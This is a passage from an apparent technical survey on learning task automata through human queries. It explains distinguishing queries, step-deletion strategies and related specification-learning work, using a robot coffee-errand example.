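In a mixed design, episodes, a description or both narrow down the possible automata, and a person is asked only about sequences that some of the remaining automata accept and others reject. A program can find such a sequence by building a product automaton from two candidates. Each state of the product is a pair of states, one from each candidate, and the product accepts a sequence when exactly one candidate accepts it. If the person is asked about a sequence that the product accepts, either answer eliminates one of the two candidates. If the product accepts nothing, the two candidates describe the same task.

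*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* uses this construction for temporal logic. Before building the product, its program searches all traces up to a fixed length, shortest first, so the user sees a short example whenever one exists. If the designer supplies an environment, this search covers only traces that are possible there. That restriction makes sense when the user has to watch the robot, but it excludes the question that would settle whether the carpet matters. The program could drop the restriction for written questions.

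The learner may need far fewer answers if it knows that the task is a list of steps in a fixed order and that no event can make the task fail. It can then start from one successful episode, ask whether the agent would still succeed without each entry in turn, and delete the entries that aren't needed. If the agent has succeeded with TV, coffee, carpet, stairs, couch, TV, stairs, seven questions reduce this to coffee, couch, TV, stairs in just over a minute. At 98% accuracy, all seven answers are right with a probability of 87%, compared with 3% for the 175 cells. If the learner repeats each question until two answers match, the probability for the seven questions rises to 99%.

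A random walk usually produces a longer successful run. If the run contains 60 labelled steps, the learner can delete whole blocks of steps and use a binary search to find each errand, which takes at most 4 · 6 = 24 questions. But these questions can't reveal a prohibition. If the agent avoided every decoration, the learner never asks whether stepping on one would have spoiled the task. A person could supply the prohibition as advice.

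Simulated tests support choosing questions on which the candidate automata disagree. For a five-state automaton with a two-symbol alphabet, Shah and colleagues' learner needed on average 23.3 labels and 14.3 comparisons when the two counted as equal effort. An L* table for an automaton of that size can have up to 75 cells. The learner also received counterexamples from a program that knew the true automaton, so these figures leave out some of the work of checking. In Shehab and colleagues' warehouse task, choosing pairs of paths at random eliminated hardly any candidates even at a length of 20, whereas choosing pairs on which the candidates disagreed succeeded by a length of 12.

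Other work applies the same principle to specifications written in ordinary language. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) translates each candidate formula into a DFA and compares it with all the others. For each candidate, it generates traces that only that candidate accepts and traces that the candidate rejects but at least one other accepts. These traces guide revisions to the formulas. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) brings in the user at the end, when two formal versions of a programmer's statement remain. In its example, the two versions differ only when the element being inserted into a data structure is null, and the programmer decides what should happen in that case. In the experiments, an automatic oracle with access to the correct version answered in place of the programmer.

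In a combined system for the coffee task, a language model could write several automata from a description. The system would then discard those that contradict the agent's episodes and ask a person about the rest. If one automaton requires the stairs immediately after the TV and another allows a carpet in between, the person's answer to a single question is enough to choose between them.

This works only if the true automaton is among the candidates. A learner that keeps only the smallest automata that fit would discard a six-state automaton in which the carpet matters, so it would never ask about the carpet. The learner therefore has to consider automata with at least one extra state. Six states and six labels allow about 10²⁸ transition tables, too many to list, so the learner has to work with a sample, as Shehab and colleagues' program does.

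People may also make more mistakes on these questions than on ordinary ones, because the program selects borderline cases. A person who would never misjudge the sequence coffee, couch, stairs may not have decided whether the task counts as complete if the robot never touched a carpet. If she were forced to choose, the program would treat her guess as a rule, so it should accept "unsure" and keep both automata until she decides.
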